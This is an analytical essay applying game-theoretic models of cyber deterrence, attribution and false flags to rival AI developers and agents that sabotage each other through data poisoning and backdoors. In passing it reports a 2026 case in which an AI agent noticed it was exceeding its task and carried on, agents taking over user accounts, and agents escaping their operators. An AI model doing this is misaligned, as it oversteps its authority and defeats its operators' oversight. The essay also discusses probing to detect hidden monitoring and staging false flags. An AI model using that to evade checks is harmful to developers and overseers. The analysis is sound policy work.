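Suppose strange traffic appears on the developer's network after 70 per cent of A's attacks and in 20 per cent of quiet periods, and the developer retaliates against A half the times it sees the traffic. A then faces a 35 per cent risk of punishment if it attacks and a 10 per cent risk if it doesn't. Only the difference of 25 percentage points deters A, because it faces the 10 per cent risk either way. A therefore attacks only if its gain would exceed a quarter of the harm retaliation would do to it. If the traffic were as common in quiet periods as after attacks,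 attacking wouldn't raise A's risk, and any gain would make an attack worthwhile, however often the developer retaliated.

The developer retaliates against a rival if it thinks the probability that the rival is guilty is above 1 − y, where y is the benefit of retaliating and the added loss if the target is innocent is set to 1. If the benefit is a quarter of that loss, the developer has to be more than 75 per cent sure that the rival is guilty.

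### Why one aggressive rival protects the others

Imagine a clue that B leaves in 60 per cent of its attacks and A in 20 per cent, and that never appears otherwise. If the two attack equally often, a developer that finds the clue should be 75 per cent sure that B is guilty. If A then starts attacking twice as often, the developer should be only 60 per cent sure when it finds the same clue, although B's behaviour has not changed. A developer that requires 70 per cent certainty before retaliating would therefore have retaliated against B before A's attacks increased, but not afterwards.

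B anticipates this, so it attacks more. That makes A less suspect whenever the evidence is ambiguous, which encourages A in turn. The model's main result is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, all of them attack at least as often as before, and usually more. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga said that if the United States expects attacks from Russia, "anybody can hack us and we would think it's likely Russia".

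The process settles down because how suspect each rival is depends on how often it attacks compared with the others. If every rival doubled its attacks, each would be as suspect as before, or slightly more so, since a smaller share of the alarms would be false. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model has exactly one equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody would gain by changing strategy alone. Economists' models of crime waves often have several equilibria, because in those models more crime overstretches the police and makes further crime safer.

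A developer therefore can't manage deterrence one rival at a time. If it blamed its most hostile rival for every attack, the less hostile ones could attack without fear of retaliation. Baliga and colleagues criticize the 2018 US cyber strategy on these grounds because it concentrated on China and Russia. In their view, neglecting lesser adversaries encourages them to attack, which also gives China and Russia more cover. The evidence for this effect is a handful of incidents that fit it, most of them false flags, and they don't show how large it is.

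### When better detection makes things worse

If ignorance of the culprit weakens deterrence, better evidence ought to strengthen it. Baliga and colleagues give two examples in which it has the opposite effect. Their first has Iran as the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia as the attackers, but it works just as well for a developer with two rival AI systems, A and B. In each round, A has an opportunity, B has one or neither does, with equal probability. These are the probabilities of what the developer sees:

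| What happened | Nothing noticed | Evidence pointing to A | Evidence pointing to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A attacks, old monitoring | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| A attacks, new monitoring | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B attacks, old or new monitoring | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The developer retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. If A attacks, it gains 1 with probability 4/5 and 1/2 with probability 1/5. If B attacks, it gains either 1 or 1/4, each with probability 1/2.

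Under the old monitoring, only B could produce evidence pointing to B, so the developer retaliates against B with complete confidence. Evidence pointing to A is slightly ambiguous, but A is 76 per cent likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the developer to retaliate. The cutoffs are 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. Both rivals are deterred when the gain is small and attack when it is large, so A takes 4/5 of its opportunities to attack and B takes 1/2.

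The new monitoring detects every attack by A, including the one-third that the developer used to miss, but those newly detected attacks look like B's. At the old rates of attack, when evidence points to B, there is now only a 38 per cent probability that B is guilty and a 62 per cent probability that A is. Neither probability is high enough to justify retaliation, so the developer stops retaliating on such evidence. B no longer risks retaliation and attacks at every opportunity. Some of those extra attacks leave evidence pointing to A, so the probability that such evidence correctly identifies A drops from 76 to 62 per cent. The developer stops retaliating on that evidence too, and A also attacks at every opportunity.

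The attack probabilities have both risen to 1, from 4/5 and 1/2, and the chance of an attack in a given round has risen from 43 to 67 per cent. The developer misses fewer attacks than before, but it no longer retaliates against any. Baliga and colleagues chose numbers that would produce this collapse, and the old system was barely above its threshold, at 76 per cent against 75. A developer with a wider margin might have lost only some of its deterrence.

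Their second example has a single rival, so nobody else could be blamed. The developer finds an anomaly after 3/4 of attacks, but also in 1/4 of periods without an attack. The rival would gain 1/3 from an attack, and the developer is willing to retaliate if the probability of guilt is at least 1/2. Neither side can always make the same choice. If the rival never attacked, the developer would dismiss every anomaly as a false alarm, so the rival could attack safely. If the rival always attacked, the developer would retaliate after every anomaly, and the rival would do better not to attack. In equilibrium, the rival attacks with a probability of 1/4 and the developer retaliates after 2/3 of anomalies.

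The developer's engineers then learn to recognise a piece of code that only this rival uses. They find it in 1/4 of attacks, and those attacks would previously have shown up only as anomalies. The developer retaliates whenever they find the code. But an anomaly without the code is now weaker evidence of an attack, because a real attack might well have contained it. The developer retaliates after only 1/3 of those anomalies, and the rival's attack probability rises to 1/3.

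At any given rate of attack, the extra evidence helps the developer choose its targets. But the rival adjusts its attacks in response, and if an attack does enough damage, the developer is worse off than before its engineers discovered the code. The developer would like to promise to treat every anomaly as seriously as before, but when it finds one without the code, it no longer has a reason to keep that promise.

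### Which improvements are safe

Baliga and colleagues sort improvements in evidence by whether they can backfire. The examples in the last column apply their results to AI developers.

| Change in the evidence | Effect on deterrence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting more attacks and identifying the attacker correctly | Never weakens it | Records that tie a poisoned batch of data to one supplier |
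| Fewer false alarms | Never weakens it | Checking for faulty chips before suspecting sabotage |
| Better detection that leaves the clues to identity unchanged | Never weakens it | Monitoring that catches more of every rival's intrusions equally |
| Missing an attack instead of blaming the wrong rival | Never weakens it | Discarding a clue that keeps implicating the wrong rival |
| Detecting more attacks whose authors are hard to identify | Can backfire | Noticing A's intrusions when they look like B's |
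| Refining evidence that already triggers retaliation | Can backfire | Finding a rival's characteristic code in some of its attacks |

Baliga and colleagues explain the counterintuitive result in the fourth row with Solar Sunrise, in which the United States suspected Iraq of intrusions that teenagers had carried out. An episode like that should make a government hesitate to retaliate for a real Iraqi attack. If the government could not detect independent hackers, evidence pointing to Iraq would be more trustworthy, and Iraq would have more reason to fear retaliation. This benefit is limited to deterrence. The deterrence model treats the damage from an attack as fixed, but a developer that misses poisoned data keeps using the AI model it trained on that data, so few developers would choose to go without detection.

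Detecting attacks whose culprits are unknown weakens deterrence only when those attacks get mixed up with evidence that used to justify retaliation. In the first example, the developer would have lost nothing if it had put the newly detected attacks in a separate "culprit unknown" category and punished nobody for them. Backdoors found by a scanner that offers no clue to who planted them probably belong in such a category. The scanner becomes a problem for deterrence if investigators feel obliged to name someone every time it finds something.

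### False flags

In a false flag attack, the attacker imitates another suspect rather than only hiding behind one. Baliga and colleagues report that, according to American authorities, Russia's military intelligence agency carried out a cyberattack during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It used North Korean internet addresses to divert suspicion. North Korea was already a natural suspect because it had earlier attacked the film company Sony Pictures. The US National Security Agency also reported that Russian hackers had used Iranian tools to get into organisations in the Middle East.

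Baliga and colleagues let one attacker in their model disguise its attacks as those of any other, to find out which suspects are most worth imitating. The attacker prefers to imitate a suspect that attacks often and is technically easy to copy. Less obviously, it also prefers one whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify. If C's real attacks almost always leave traces that point to C, a developer that finds such traces will have little doubt that C is responsible, and the imitator will be safe.

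OpenAI's agents would have met most of these criteria once investigators published a list of their habits after the break-in of July 2026. No public evidence suggests that anyone has framed them. But making agents easy to recognise, so that others can hold their developer responsible, also makes them more useful to an imitator.

A reputation for aggression can also protect a state that has one. In 2009 researchers traced GhostNet, a spying operation that had infiltrated government and commercial networks around the world, to China, but acknowledged that another state might have run it from there to mislead them. Baliga and colleagues cite the security writers Singer and Friedman, who point out that the same doubt lets real Chinese attackers deny responsibility. According to Kellogg Insight, this doubt also explains why the United States did not retaliate for Titan Rain, a series of intrusions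 in the early 2000s in which hackers took helicopter specifications and plans for a NASA Mars orbiter.

In the model, attackers imitate others only to avoid punishment, but some attackers would want to provoke the retaliation itself. Baliga told Kellogg Insight that anyone hoping to start a war between the United States and China had every reason to stage an attack that looked Chinese. The model leaves out this motive because no attacker in it gains or loses when the defender punishes someone else. Rival AI agents competing for the same lead might gain a great deal. If A attacks B and B retaliates against C, A benefits from both the attack and the retaliation. The model therefore probably understates the appeal of false flags among such rivals.

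### Promising a reply in advance

Once an attack has happened, the developer can no longer deter it. The developer then weighs the benefit of hitting the guilty rival against the risk of hitting an innocent one, and it sometimes lets an attacker go even though it would have done better to threaten retaliation beforehand. A binding promise to retaliate would solve this problem. States come close to making one when they publish a military doctrine and penalise commanders who depart from it, or when they delegate the decision to retaliate. The United States has left many such decisions to the head of its Cyber Command.

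Baliga and colleagues prove that a defender that can bind itself in this way never faces more attacks than one that can't, and usually faces fewer. Under the best promise, the defender retaliates more often after some signals but may retaliate less often after others. In their example, a single rival has an opportunity to attack in half of all rounds, and its gain from attacking is either 1/4 or 1, with equal probability.

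| What the developer sees | Probability after an attack | Probability if no attack | Retaliation without a promise | Retaliation with the best promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguous evidence | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Strong evidence | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Without a promise, attacking adds only 1/6 to the rival's risk of punishment, so the rival always attacks when it can. With the promise, attacking adds 1/4, which is just enough to deter the rival when the gain is small. The chance of an attack in any round falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

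Ambiguous evidence is equally common whether or not there has been an attack, so retaliating on it deters nobody. A developer that has made no promise still retaliates on it half the time, because attacks are so frequent that ambiguous evidence means a 50 per cent chance of guilt. The promise halves the number of attacks, so that chance falls to 25 per cent and the developer does better not to retaliate on ambiguous evidence.

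As attacks become rarer, strong evidence becomes less reliable, and in this example it ends up meaning only a 50 per cent chance of guilt. To keep its promise, the developer must then sometimes retaliate on evidence it would otherwise consider too weak. If it broke the promise, the rival would go back to attacking at every opportunity.

Some American writers have called for tougher retaliation in general. For example, Richard Clarke and Robert Knake proposed in 2010 that governments should answer for any cyberattack that comes from their territory, whoever ordered it. Baliga and colleagues object that the origin of an attack is often poor evidence, so this rule would deter more guilty parties but also punish more innocent ones. They would concentrate the threat on the rivals that are easiest to deter, either because their attacks are easy to attribute or because a slightly higher risk would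 change their minds. These may not be the most hostile rivals. In the example, no promise to retaliate stops the rival when its gain is 1, and the whole improvement comes from the occasions when its gain is 1/4.

Giving the defender a more destructive weapon never weakens deterrence in the model, but giving it a milder one can. Suppose a developer can only answer sabotage by permanently cutting a rival off from a service that both need. If it gains the option of a one-day suspension, it will be tempted to use that in doubtful cases where it would previously have cut the rival off. Libicki's warning that a heavier threat may be less believable still holds, because the model assumes that the defender would retaliate if it were certain who was guilty. That assumption is more plausible for a severe reply to severe damage than for a severe reply to a minor intrusion.

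### When blaming someone is worth it

A victim that correctly identifies its attacker may still gain nothing by accusing it. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, analyse a game in which an attacker may or may not be vulnerable to blame. An accusation hurts a vulnerable attacker, perhaps because it depends on its reputation or is open to a counterattack, but if the attacker is not vulnerable, it loses nothing and the victim looks weak.

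A victim that doesn't know which kind of attacker it faces should blame it if the probability that it is vulnerable is greater than

(C − n) / (g + C),

where g is the victim's gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker, C is the cost of blaming one that is not, and n is the cost of doing nothing. If g is 10, C is 20 and n is 5, the victim needs a probability above 50 per cent. If public anger raises the cost of inaction to 14, 20 per cent is enough. Pressure to do something therefore leads victims to make accusations on weaker grounds, without anyone having found new evidence.

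In this game, an attacker that is not vulnerable always attacks, no matter how good the victim's investigators are. Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving its attribution, and would do better to reduce the attacker's gain or make blame more harmful. Baliga and colleagues doubt the value of attribution for a different reason. In their model, better evidence can make retaliation less likely, whereas in the game Edwards and colleagues study, it may not lead to anything that hurts the attacker.

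The game helps explain why victims sometimes don't accuse anyone. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack, let alone blame Israel. Edwards and colleagues argue that Syria probably knew who was responsible but could not respond effectively, and that an accusation would only have revealed this. They suggest that Iran's slowness to blame anyone for Stuxnet could have been rational for the same reason. A rival whose victim stays silent therefore can't tell whether the victim noticed nothing, suspects someone else, or knows who was responsible but can't respond effectively.

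How much an accusation hurts an AI rival would depend on who or what is behind the agent. An accusation can damage a company's standing with its customers, investors and regulators. An agent that has escaped its operator and runs on rented or stolen machines has no reputation to lose, so blaming it would do little beyond warning others.

Edwards and colleagues also show how an accident or a third party can end a peace between two rivals. If B wrongly blames A and retaliates, A becomes the victim of an unprovoked attack and must decide whether to hit back. The 2026 intrusions were accidents of this sort. Had the developers been hostile to each other, the victim might have retaliated before anyone checked the logs.

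### Claiming to be strong

In both models, retaliation can hurt an attacker only if the defender is able to carry it out, and attackers may not know whether it is. The Stimson Center (2025), a research institute in Washington, argues that cyber deterrence is mainly a matter of political resolve and recommends that states improve how they signal to their adversaries. But a defender can't easily prove its strength, because many cyber weapons exploit flaws that the target doesn't know about, and demonstrating such a weapon would let the target repair the flaw. The defender can only describe its strength in words, which takes no effort and gives attackers nothing to check.

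Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, study such claims in a version of Baliga and colleagues' model with one attacker. The defender's capacity to retaliate is high or low, and the defender announces one or the other before the attacker decides whether to attack. Complete honesty can't last, because if the attacker believed every claim of strength, weak defenders would claim to be strong too. Sometimes, though, partial honesty can last, with strong defenders always claiming to be strong and weak ones doing so only some of the time.

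In one of the two numerical cases in their 2019 working paper, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk*, partly honest announcements reduce the probability of an attack slightly, from 0.772 to 0.715. Unexpectedly, the reduction comes from admissions of weakness. The paper's formulas imply that the attacker strikes about 41 per cent of the time after such an admission and about 87 per cent of the time after a claim of strength. In this equilibrium, a defender that has claimed strength retaliates in every round, whether or not it has seen signs of an attack, so the attacker gains little by holding back, whereas a defender that has admitted weakness retaliates only when it has evidence. As in Baliga and colleagues' cutoff, the attacker's choice depends on how much holding back would reduce its risk of retaliation.

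In the other case, announcements raise the probability of an attack from 0.260 to 0.729, yet the defender's expected loss falls slightly, from 0.260 to 0.249, on a scale where each attack counts as a loss of 1. The defender makes fewer mistaken retaliations because most of its suspicions are now correct, and the extra attacks come mostly when it is best able to retaliate. A developer would have to be very sure of its estimates before inviting nearly three times as many attacks for such a small benefit, and hidden damage to a model is among the harder losses to estimate.

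### Do AI rivals fit the assumptions?

Baliga and colleagues assume that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is. They acknowledge that secretly improving its evidence could only help a defender, but they expect their results to hold if attackers know roughly what the defender can see. States often can't observe an adversary's cyber capabilities, according to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine. AI developers may know more about each other in some ways, because researchers publish methods for detecting backdoors and a rival can test its poison against them. But a developer can much more easily keep secret what it monitors inside its own network.

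Keeping the new monitoring secret would have prevented the collapse in the first example, at least for a while. A and B would have gone on attacking at the old rates, and the developer would have made better decisions about whom to punish. But monitoring that rivals don't know about adds nothing to deterrence, and B might eventually have noticed that nobody was punishing it. AI agents could notice such a change sooner by making many small intrusions and watching for a response, although a lack of response is hard to interpret.

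Copies of an AI model cause a different difficulty. The deterrence model treats attackers as separate parties, each with its own gains and fear of punishment. Suppose 20 customers run the same AI model, and an investigator proves that this AI model carried out an attack. If the customers are equally suspect, each has a 5 per cent probability of being guilty, and a developer that requires 75 per cent before retaliating will not punish any of them. If the developer punished all 20, it would punish 19 innocent customers.

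If one owner runs all 20 copies for the same purpose, the developer doesn't need to know which of them attacked. It can treat them as a single attacker, provided the penalty reaches something they share, such as the owner's money or computing power. Deleting the guilty copy would be a trivial penalty if the other 19 could carry on its work. Copies do make attribution harder when they work for different owners.

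The model also treats attackers and defenders as separate parties, while rival agents would be both. In a point they leave for later work, Baliga and colleagues note that if A wrongly retaliates against C, and C can identify A, the conflict may spread. If C can't tell who hit it, it may do nothing, in which case the conflict would stop there. Between AI rivals that retaliate covertly, the same uncertainty that weakens deterrence might therefore also stop some mistakes from escalating.

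An AI system might be able to threaten retaliation more credibly than a state. A government can back down or lose an election, whereas software can be written to retaliate whenever the evidence passes a certain threshold. If the rival could inspect that software, it could verify the threat, unlike the unverifiable talk that Welburn and colleagues study. But the rival would need proof that the program it inspected was the one actually running, and that the developer could not retrain it or switch it off before it retaliated. Inspection would also show the rival how much evidence triggers retaliation, so it could stay just below the threshold.

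Automatic retaliation would especially attract anyone planning a false flag, because they would only have to plant enough evidence to trigger it. Baliga warned in Kellogg Insight that others may exploit a policy of retaliating on noisy evidence. A human commander can hesitate when a case looks too neat, as investigators of GhostNet did when the trail led to China. A system that can't hesitate makes a more credible threat, but it is also easier to trick into attacking the wrong party. A rival might also subvert the system so that it never fires or fires at the wrong target, and the developer would not find out until it needed the system.

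## Can an attacker be deterred without being identified?

In the models of retaliation, a victim has to settle on a suspect before it can punish anyone. Some scholars think this overstates the problem. They argue that attackers who do serious damage rarely stay anonymous, or that a victim can deter an attacker it never identifies. They were writing about states, and covert subversion between AI agents is a harder test of both arguments than most of the attacks they discuss.

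### Do serious attackers stay hidden?

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, argued in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that attackers find it harder to stay hidden as the stakes rise, because victims investigate serious attacks more thoroughly. Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, cites Lindsay and similarly argues that a badly hurt victim is more determined to punish someone, and that a severe attack has fewer suspects because fewer parties are capable of one. Blagden considers North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures too crude and too minor to show whether major powers can deter each other from something worse. He notes that no major power had suffered a cyberattack with mass casualties as of December 2019.

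That record is weak evidence either way. Blagden acknowledges that nobody can count the attacks that states considered and then dropped for fear of retaliation, so only the failures of deterrence are visible. Major powers may also have held back because they had no use for such an attack.

The break-ins of 2026 loosely fit Lindsay's argument. Hugging Face noticed the large breach in July within days, but the smaller probing in May went unidentified for about four months. However, a victim decides how hard to investigate based on the damage it notices, and covert subversion can do great damage that looks like bad luck, as Stuxnet did at Natanz. A developer whose new model is slightly worse at research than it should be could lose its lead over a rival without opening an investigation.

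The number of capable attackers may not shrink much either. Souly and colleagues needed about 250 poisoned documents to plant a simple backdoor, regardless of the model's size, so that part of an attack gets no harder as the target becomes more valuable. Lindsay's argument is more convincing for an attack that makes a leading model subtly bad at one kind of research, because this would take much more skill and few parties could both do it and check that it had worked.

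An attacker also can't be sure that it has covered its tracks. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin 2016) argues that deterrence in cyberspace is possible only because of this risk. The risk can last for years. Nye describes a theft of 76 million addresses from JPMorgan Chase that many people blamed on Russia until the US Justice Department identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American. A developer that keeps its old training data could search it again whenever detection methods improve, so whoever poisoned the data also has to worry about future investigators. The risk of later discovery wouldn't deter a rival that expected to be far ahead by the time anyone found out.

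Nye calls attribution a matter of degree, partly because different audiences need different amounts of proof. A government considering retaliation wants high confidence, but it can rely on secret intelligence as well as technical traces. The public wants evidence it can see, and publishing evidence can ruin the source. After the Sony attack, the American government at first withheld how it knew that North Korea was responsible, and many technical experts doubted the claim. Their doubts eased when a leak suggested that the United States had access to North Korean networks, but by then the source was no longer secret. An AI developer could face the same choice if its best evidence came from monitoring that its rivals didn't know about. It might be sure enough to cut off a rival's access to its services, yet unable to persuade a court or its customers without exposing the monitoring.

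### Economic ties and norms

Besides punishment, Nye lists denial, economic ties and norms as restraints on attackers. Like denial, economic ties don't depend on attribution, because an attacker that relies on its victim economically hurts itself even if nobody identifies it. In 2009 China's army urged the government to sell some of its dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. The central bank pointed out how much this would cost China, and the government agreed. Nye doubts that such ties would restrain North Korea much, since it is far less involved in the world economy.

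Rival AI developers also have ties, since they buy chips from the same manufacturers and train on some of the same public text. An attack that disabled a shared supplier would hurt the attacker as well. An attacker that poisons public text can more easily avoid harming itself, because it knows which documents it planted and can leave them out of its own training data. Ties also restrain a developer less if it expects a decisive advantage from getting ahead, and an agent that has escaped its operator and runs on stolen machines may have no ties at all.

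Nye points out that norms work by damaging the reputation of anyone who breaks them, which requires some attribution. He thought states would find it easier to ban attacks on certain targets, such as civilian power grids in peacetime, than to ban certain software, because a weapon and a harmless program can differ by a single line of code. AI developers could similarly agree not to poison public datasets. That would be more practical than banning poisoning methods, which researchers need to study defences.

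A norm that the attacker accepts can restrain it even if nobody would find out about the attack. Developers might train their agents to refuse to sabotage others even when they could get away with it. The July 2026 break-in is a reason to be cautious about relying on this, because one of OpenAI's agents noted that it was exceeding its task and carried on.

### Threatening what the attacker wants

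Blagden mainly argues that a victim needs to know what the attacker values rather than who it is. He defines coercion as inflicting losses on others to change their behaviour. A coercer has to reveal what change it wants, or nobody could comply, and that demand reveals an interest the victim can threaten. If Russia knew that a NATO member had attacked it but not which one, it could still retaliate against something all the members value. The guilty country would avoid exposure but would still suffer the loss.

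Blagden applies this to Stuxnet. Iran could work out that the attack came from Israel, the United States or possibly one of their allies, all of which cared about the security of America's allies in the Middle East. Blagden thinks Iran may have retaliated against the whole group by attacking Israel through Hezbollah and Hamas, American finance with a cyberattack, and Saudi Arabia's oil company, Aramco. In his view, Iran failed to deter Stuxnet mainly because it was militarily weak, rather than because the attackers were anonymous. But Iran could only narrow down the suspects after outsiders had exposed the worm.

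Covert subversion makes no demands, so it may not reveal the attacker's interests. Blagden concedes that Stuxnet was not an open threat either, but argues that a secret attack gains the attacker nothing until the attacker uses the results, which exposes the attack's purpose. China put stolen data about the American F-35 fighter into its own aircraft and radar designs, where others could recognise it. If China stole the secret of quieter submarines but never built any for fear of revealing the theft, it would gain nothing.

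The same reasoning works for stolen AI models and for some backdoors. If a company's purchasing agent begins to favour one supplier for no good reason, investigators can see who benefits. The reasoning works badly for sabotage. A developer that ruins a competitor's training run benefits just by continuing to train and sell its own models against a weaker competitor, so investigators see no sudden change in its behaviour. The victim's other competitors also benefit and have the same obvious motive, so investigators cannot easily use either to single out the attacker.

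A victim that discovers sabotage has an obvious suspect if there are only two leading developers, but if there are six, it has five rivals to consider, as well as governments, investors who bet against its shares, and perhaps an AI agent whose aims are unknown. *Honing Cyber Attribution* warns that inferring guilt from motive leads investigators to accuse innocent parties, because motives are as common in cyberspace as the means of attack. For example, Iraq had a motive for the Solar Sunrise intrusions, but teenagers carried them out.

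Blagden suggests that a wrongly suspected party could prove its innocence by giving up whatever it had gained from the attack. For example, a developer could pause its training until the victim caught up. But few innocent companies would surrender a lead they thought they had earned, so a refusal would be weak evidence of guilt. A guilty company could also agree to the pause to appear innocent, if it could withstand the delay.

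A victim that has identified its attacker may still not know what to punish. *Extending the 'Attribution Problem'*, by Sakellariadis, argues that operations with indirect effects and several possible purposes discourage states from relying on punishment, because the victim needs more time to analyse them and has more to establish. A developer that finds a rival's backdoor in its model would still have to work out whether the rival meant to spy, to sabotage the developer's work or to keep the backdoor for later use.

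If the attacker's interests are unclear, Blagden's last resort is for the victim to threaten everyone who might have benefited. Lindsay had objected that punishing many for the acts of a few is unpopular and illegitimate, and may embolden opponents. Blagden replies that a strong victim might accept those drawbacks if enough were at stake.

### Suspending cooperation after any bad outcome

Economists have studied when a threat against a whole group works. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyses a cartel, a group of companies that agree to restrict their sales to keep prices high. Each company can see the market price but not how much the others sell. A low price might mean that one of them cheated by selling more, or that customers wanted less. The cartel can hold together without knowing who cheated, or whether anyone did, if all its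 members respond to a low price by competing freely for a time and then return to the agreement.

If the threat of a price war works, no cartel member cheats, and weak demand causes every price war. The members must still fight those price wars, because otherwise cheating would be safe.

Rival AI developers could make a similar arrangement. They agree not to tamper with each other's models, and they exchange something useful, such as warnings about security flaws. Whenever a major training run fails, they suspend the exchange for a time, whatever the cause. Sabotage then doesn't pay if

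gain ≤ (s − f) × P,

where s is the chance of a failed run if a developer commits sabotage, f is the chance if nobody does, and P is what the saboteur loses during the suspension. As with the cutoff in the model that Baliga and colleagues use, only the added risk deters.

Suppose that sabotage would gain a developer 2 and that one run in ten fails by chance, so f is 0.1.

| Chance of failure with sabotage (s) | Smallest loss that deters (P) | Cost of false triggers per period (f × P) |
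|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.15 | 40 | 4 |
| 0.11 | 200 | 20 |
| 0.1 | no loss is enough | – |

The last column shows what honest developers lose on average because runs also fail by chance. Cooperation is worth protecting only if its value exceeds this loss. If cooperation is worth 4 a period to each developer, and future periods matter as much as the present one, a two-period suspension is enough to deter sabotage when s is 0.5. When s is 0.2, the suspension has to last ten periods. A run fails by chance about once in every ten periods of cooperation, so the developers would spend about half their time not cooperating even if nobody attacked. When s is 0.15, they would have to end cooperation permanently after the first failed run, and even that would only just deter sabotage.

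The table treats the gain as fixed, which is too pessimistic for some attacks. If a saboteur benefits only when the victim's run fails, an attack that rarely causes a failure also rarely benefits the saboteur. The expected gain is then (s − f) multiplied by the benefit from one failed run, and the condition becomes that P is at least as large as that benefit. A saboteur is more dangerous if it can benefit without triggering the suspension. It might make a model slightly worse without making the run fail, or plant a backdoor that does nothing until someone uses it. With the threat of suspension, the victim doesn't have to identify the attacker, but someone still has to notice the harm.

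Larger groups lose more to false triggers. If ten developers suspend cooperation whenever any one of their runs fails, the chance of a suspension without sabotage in each period of cooperation rises from 10 to 65 per cent. Sabotage that raises one victim's chance of failure to 0.5 adds only about 15 percentage points to the chance of a suspension, instead of 40. P has to be about 13, and each developer loses about 8.4 a period to false triggers. The group could wait for several failures before suspending, but then a saboteur that ruined a single run would often go unpunished.

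The cartel members also all see the same price, while usually only the developer knows when a training run has failed. A developer might hide a failure to reassure its investors, or invent one to get out of the agreement. A rival outside the agreement, or one that gains when the others stop cooperating, might sabotage a training run to trigger the suspension.

### When different suspects leave different evidence

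Suspending cooperation hurts the innocent along with the guilty. A group can spare the innocent some of this harm if the evidence at least favours one suspect over another. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, state the condition precisely. For any two players, any wrongdoing by one must produce different probabilities of evidence from any wrongdoing by the other. The evidence from a single incident therefore doesn't have to prove who was guilty.

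If this holds and the players care enough about the future, almost any outcome that gives each player more than that player could guarantee on its own can be stable. That includes cooperation without attacks, though the theorem doesn't imply that the players will reach it.

For example, two developers, A and B, might find one of two traces after an incident, with these probabilities:

| What happened | Trace X | Trace Y |
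|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10% | 10% |
| A attacks | 50% | 10% |
| B attacks | 10% | 50% |

A and B agree that A will give B computing time worth 5 whenever X appears, and that B will do the same for A whenever Y appears. If A attacks, its chance of having to give B computing time rises by 40 percentage points, so it loses 2 on average, which cancels its gain of 2 from the attack. If neither attacks, each gives and receives an average of 0.5 a period, so false alarms cause no net loss on average. Under the suspension, each would have lost 0.5 a period.

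The developer that pays after an incident is probably innocent, since the agreement deters both developers from attacking. The defender in Baliga and colleagues' model would refuse to punish on such evidence, because it considers only whether the suspect is guilty this time. A and B pay because refusing would end an agreement worth more to them than one payment.

If attacks by A and B left the same trace, making A compensate B whenever that trace appeared would reward B for attacking. The developers would then have to go back to a punishment that hurts both. A good false flag has a similar effect. If A learned to leave the trace that B's attacks usually leave, B would have to compensate A after A attacked it.

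AI agents could easily fail to meet the condition. Rivals can read the same papers on data poisoning and use the same methods, and customers who rent the same model have agents that behave in the same ways.

### Do players forgive harm that may be an accident?

Economists have run experiments to see whether people actually behave as these theories suggest they could. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to exploit the other. The game sometimes changed the move a player had chosen, so a person who saw a hostile move couldn't tell whether the other player had meant it.

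The players cooperated substantially more when the payoffs made cooperation a possible equilibrium. In those games, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies didn't retaliate after a first hostile move, and many tried to return to cooperation after punishing the other player. Strategies varied a great deal, which the economists took as a sign that the players had not fully learned how others were playing. FORRT's online record of replications lists a successful 2016 replication of *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* by Camerer and colleagues.

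*The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* reports a laboratory test of Green and Porter's theory. The data broadly fitted the idea of price wars, but permanent price wars matched the players' behaviour better than the temporary ones in the theory. If the AI developers in the earlier example behaved this way, their cooperation would last ten periods on average and never resume.

Monitoring was a key factor in the players' collusion. Information about demand, which would help them recognise when the price had fallen without anyone cheating, did not help and in some cases may have reduced cooperation. A laboratory market is very different from a training run, but if the result carried over to AI developers, they would gain more from observing each other than from diagnosing their own failed runs.

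The first experiment is probably better evidence about accidents than about anonymous sabotage. Each player had only one opponent, so it always knew who had hurt it, though not whether the harm was deliberate. Hugging Face was in a similar position once OpenAI had identified its agents, and the two companies reached a private settlement. Ignoring a first offence is also much safer in a game with many small losses than in a contest where one successful attack could decide the outcome.

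AI agents may not be as patient as these players. A developer can train or instruct its agents to overlook a first offence, which is easier than changing how people react. But a rival that learns of the instruction can expect to attack once without retaliation, and perhaps once against every copy of the agent that keeps its own record of offences.

### Making AI agents identifiable

Developers and governments could make AI agents easier to tell apart, rather than accept that attackers will stay anonymous. An agent identifier works like a number plate. The agent attaches it to each request, and the site receiving the request can look up who is responsible for the agent. To make the identifier hard to forge, the operator can sign it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, but only the holder of the key can produce it. If 20 customers run the same model, the site can use the identifiers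 to tell them apart even though their agents behave identically.

An attacker can leave its identifier off, so the scheme does little unless sites turn away agents that don't have one. An unidentified agent would then have to pass as a human or steal an identity. OpenAI's agents did something close to stealing identities in May 2026, when they took over two Hugging Face user accounts. If each account had carried a verified identifier, the evidence would have pointed to two innocent users. A stolen identifier makes a convincing false flag, and it becomes more convincing as more people trust the scheme.

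Identifiers would also do little against data poisoning as long as people and programs can publish text anonymously. Websites would have to verify their authors and attach that information to the text, and many would refuse or be unable to do so for existing pages.

Shared incident logs could help where identifiers don't. A company with one failed training run will probably blame bad luck. If five companies compare records and find that their runs all failed after they had collected text from the same website, they can start by investigating that website. A large shared record would also show how often runs fail by chance, which developers need to know to decide how long to suspend cooperation.

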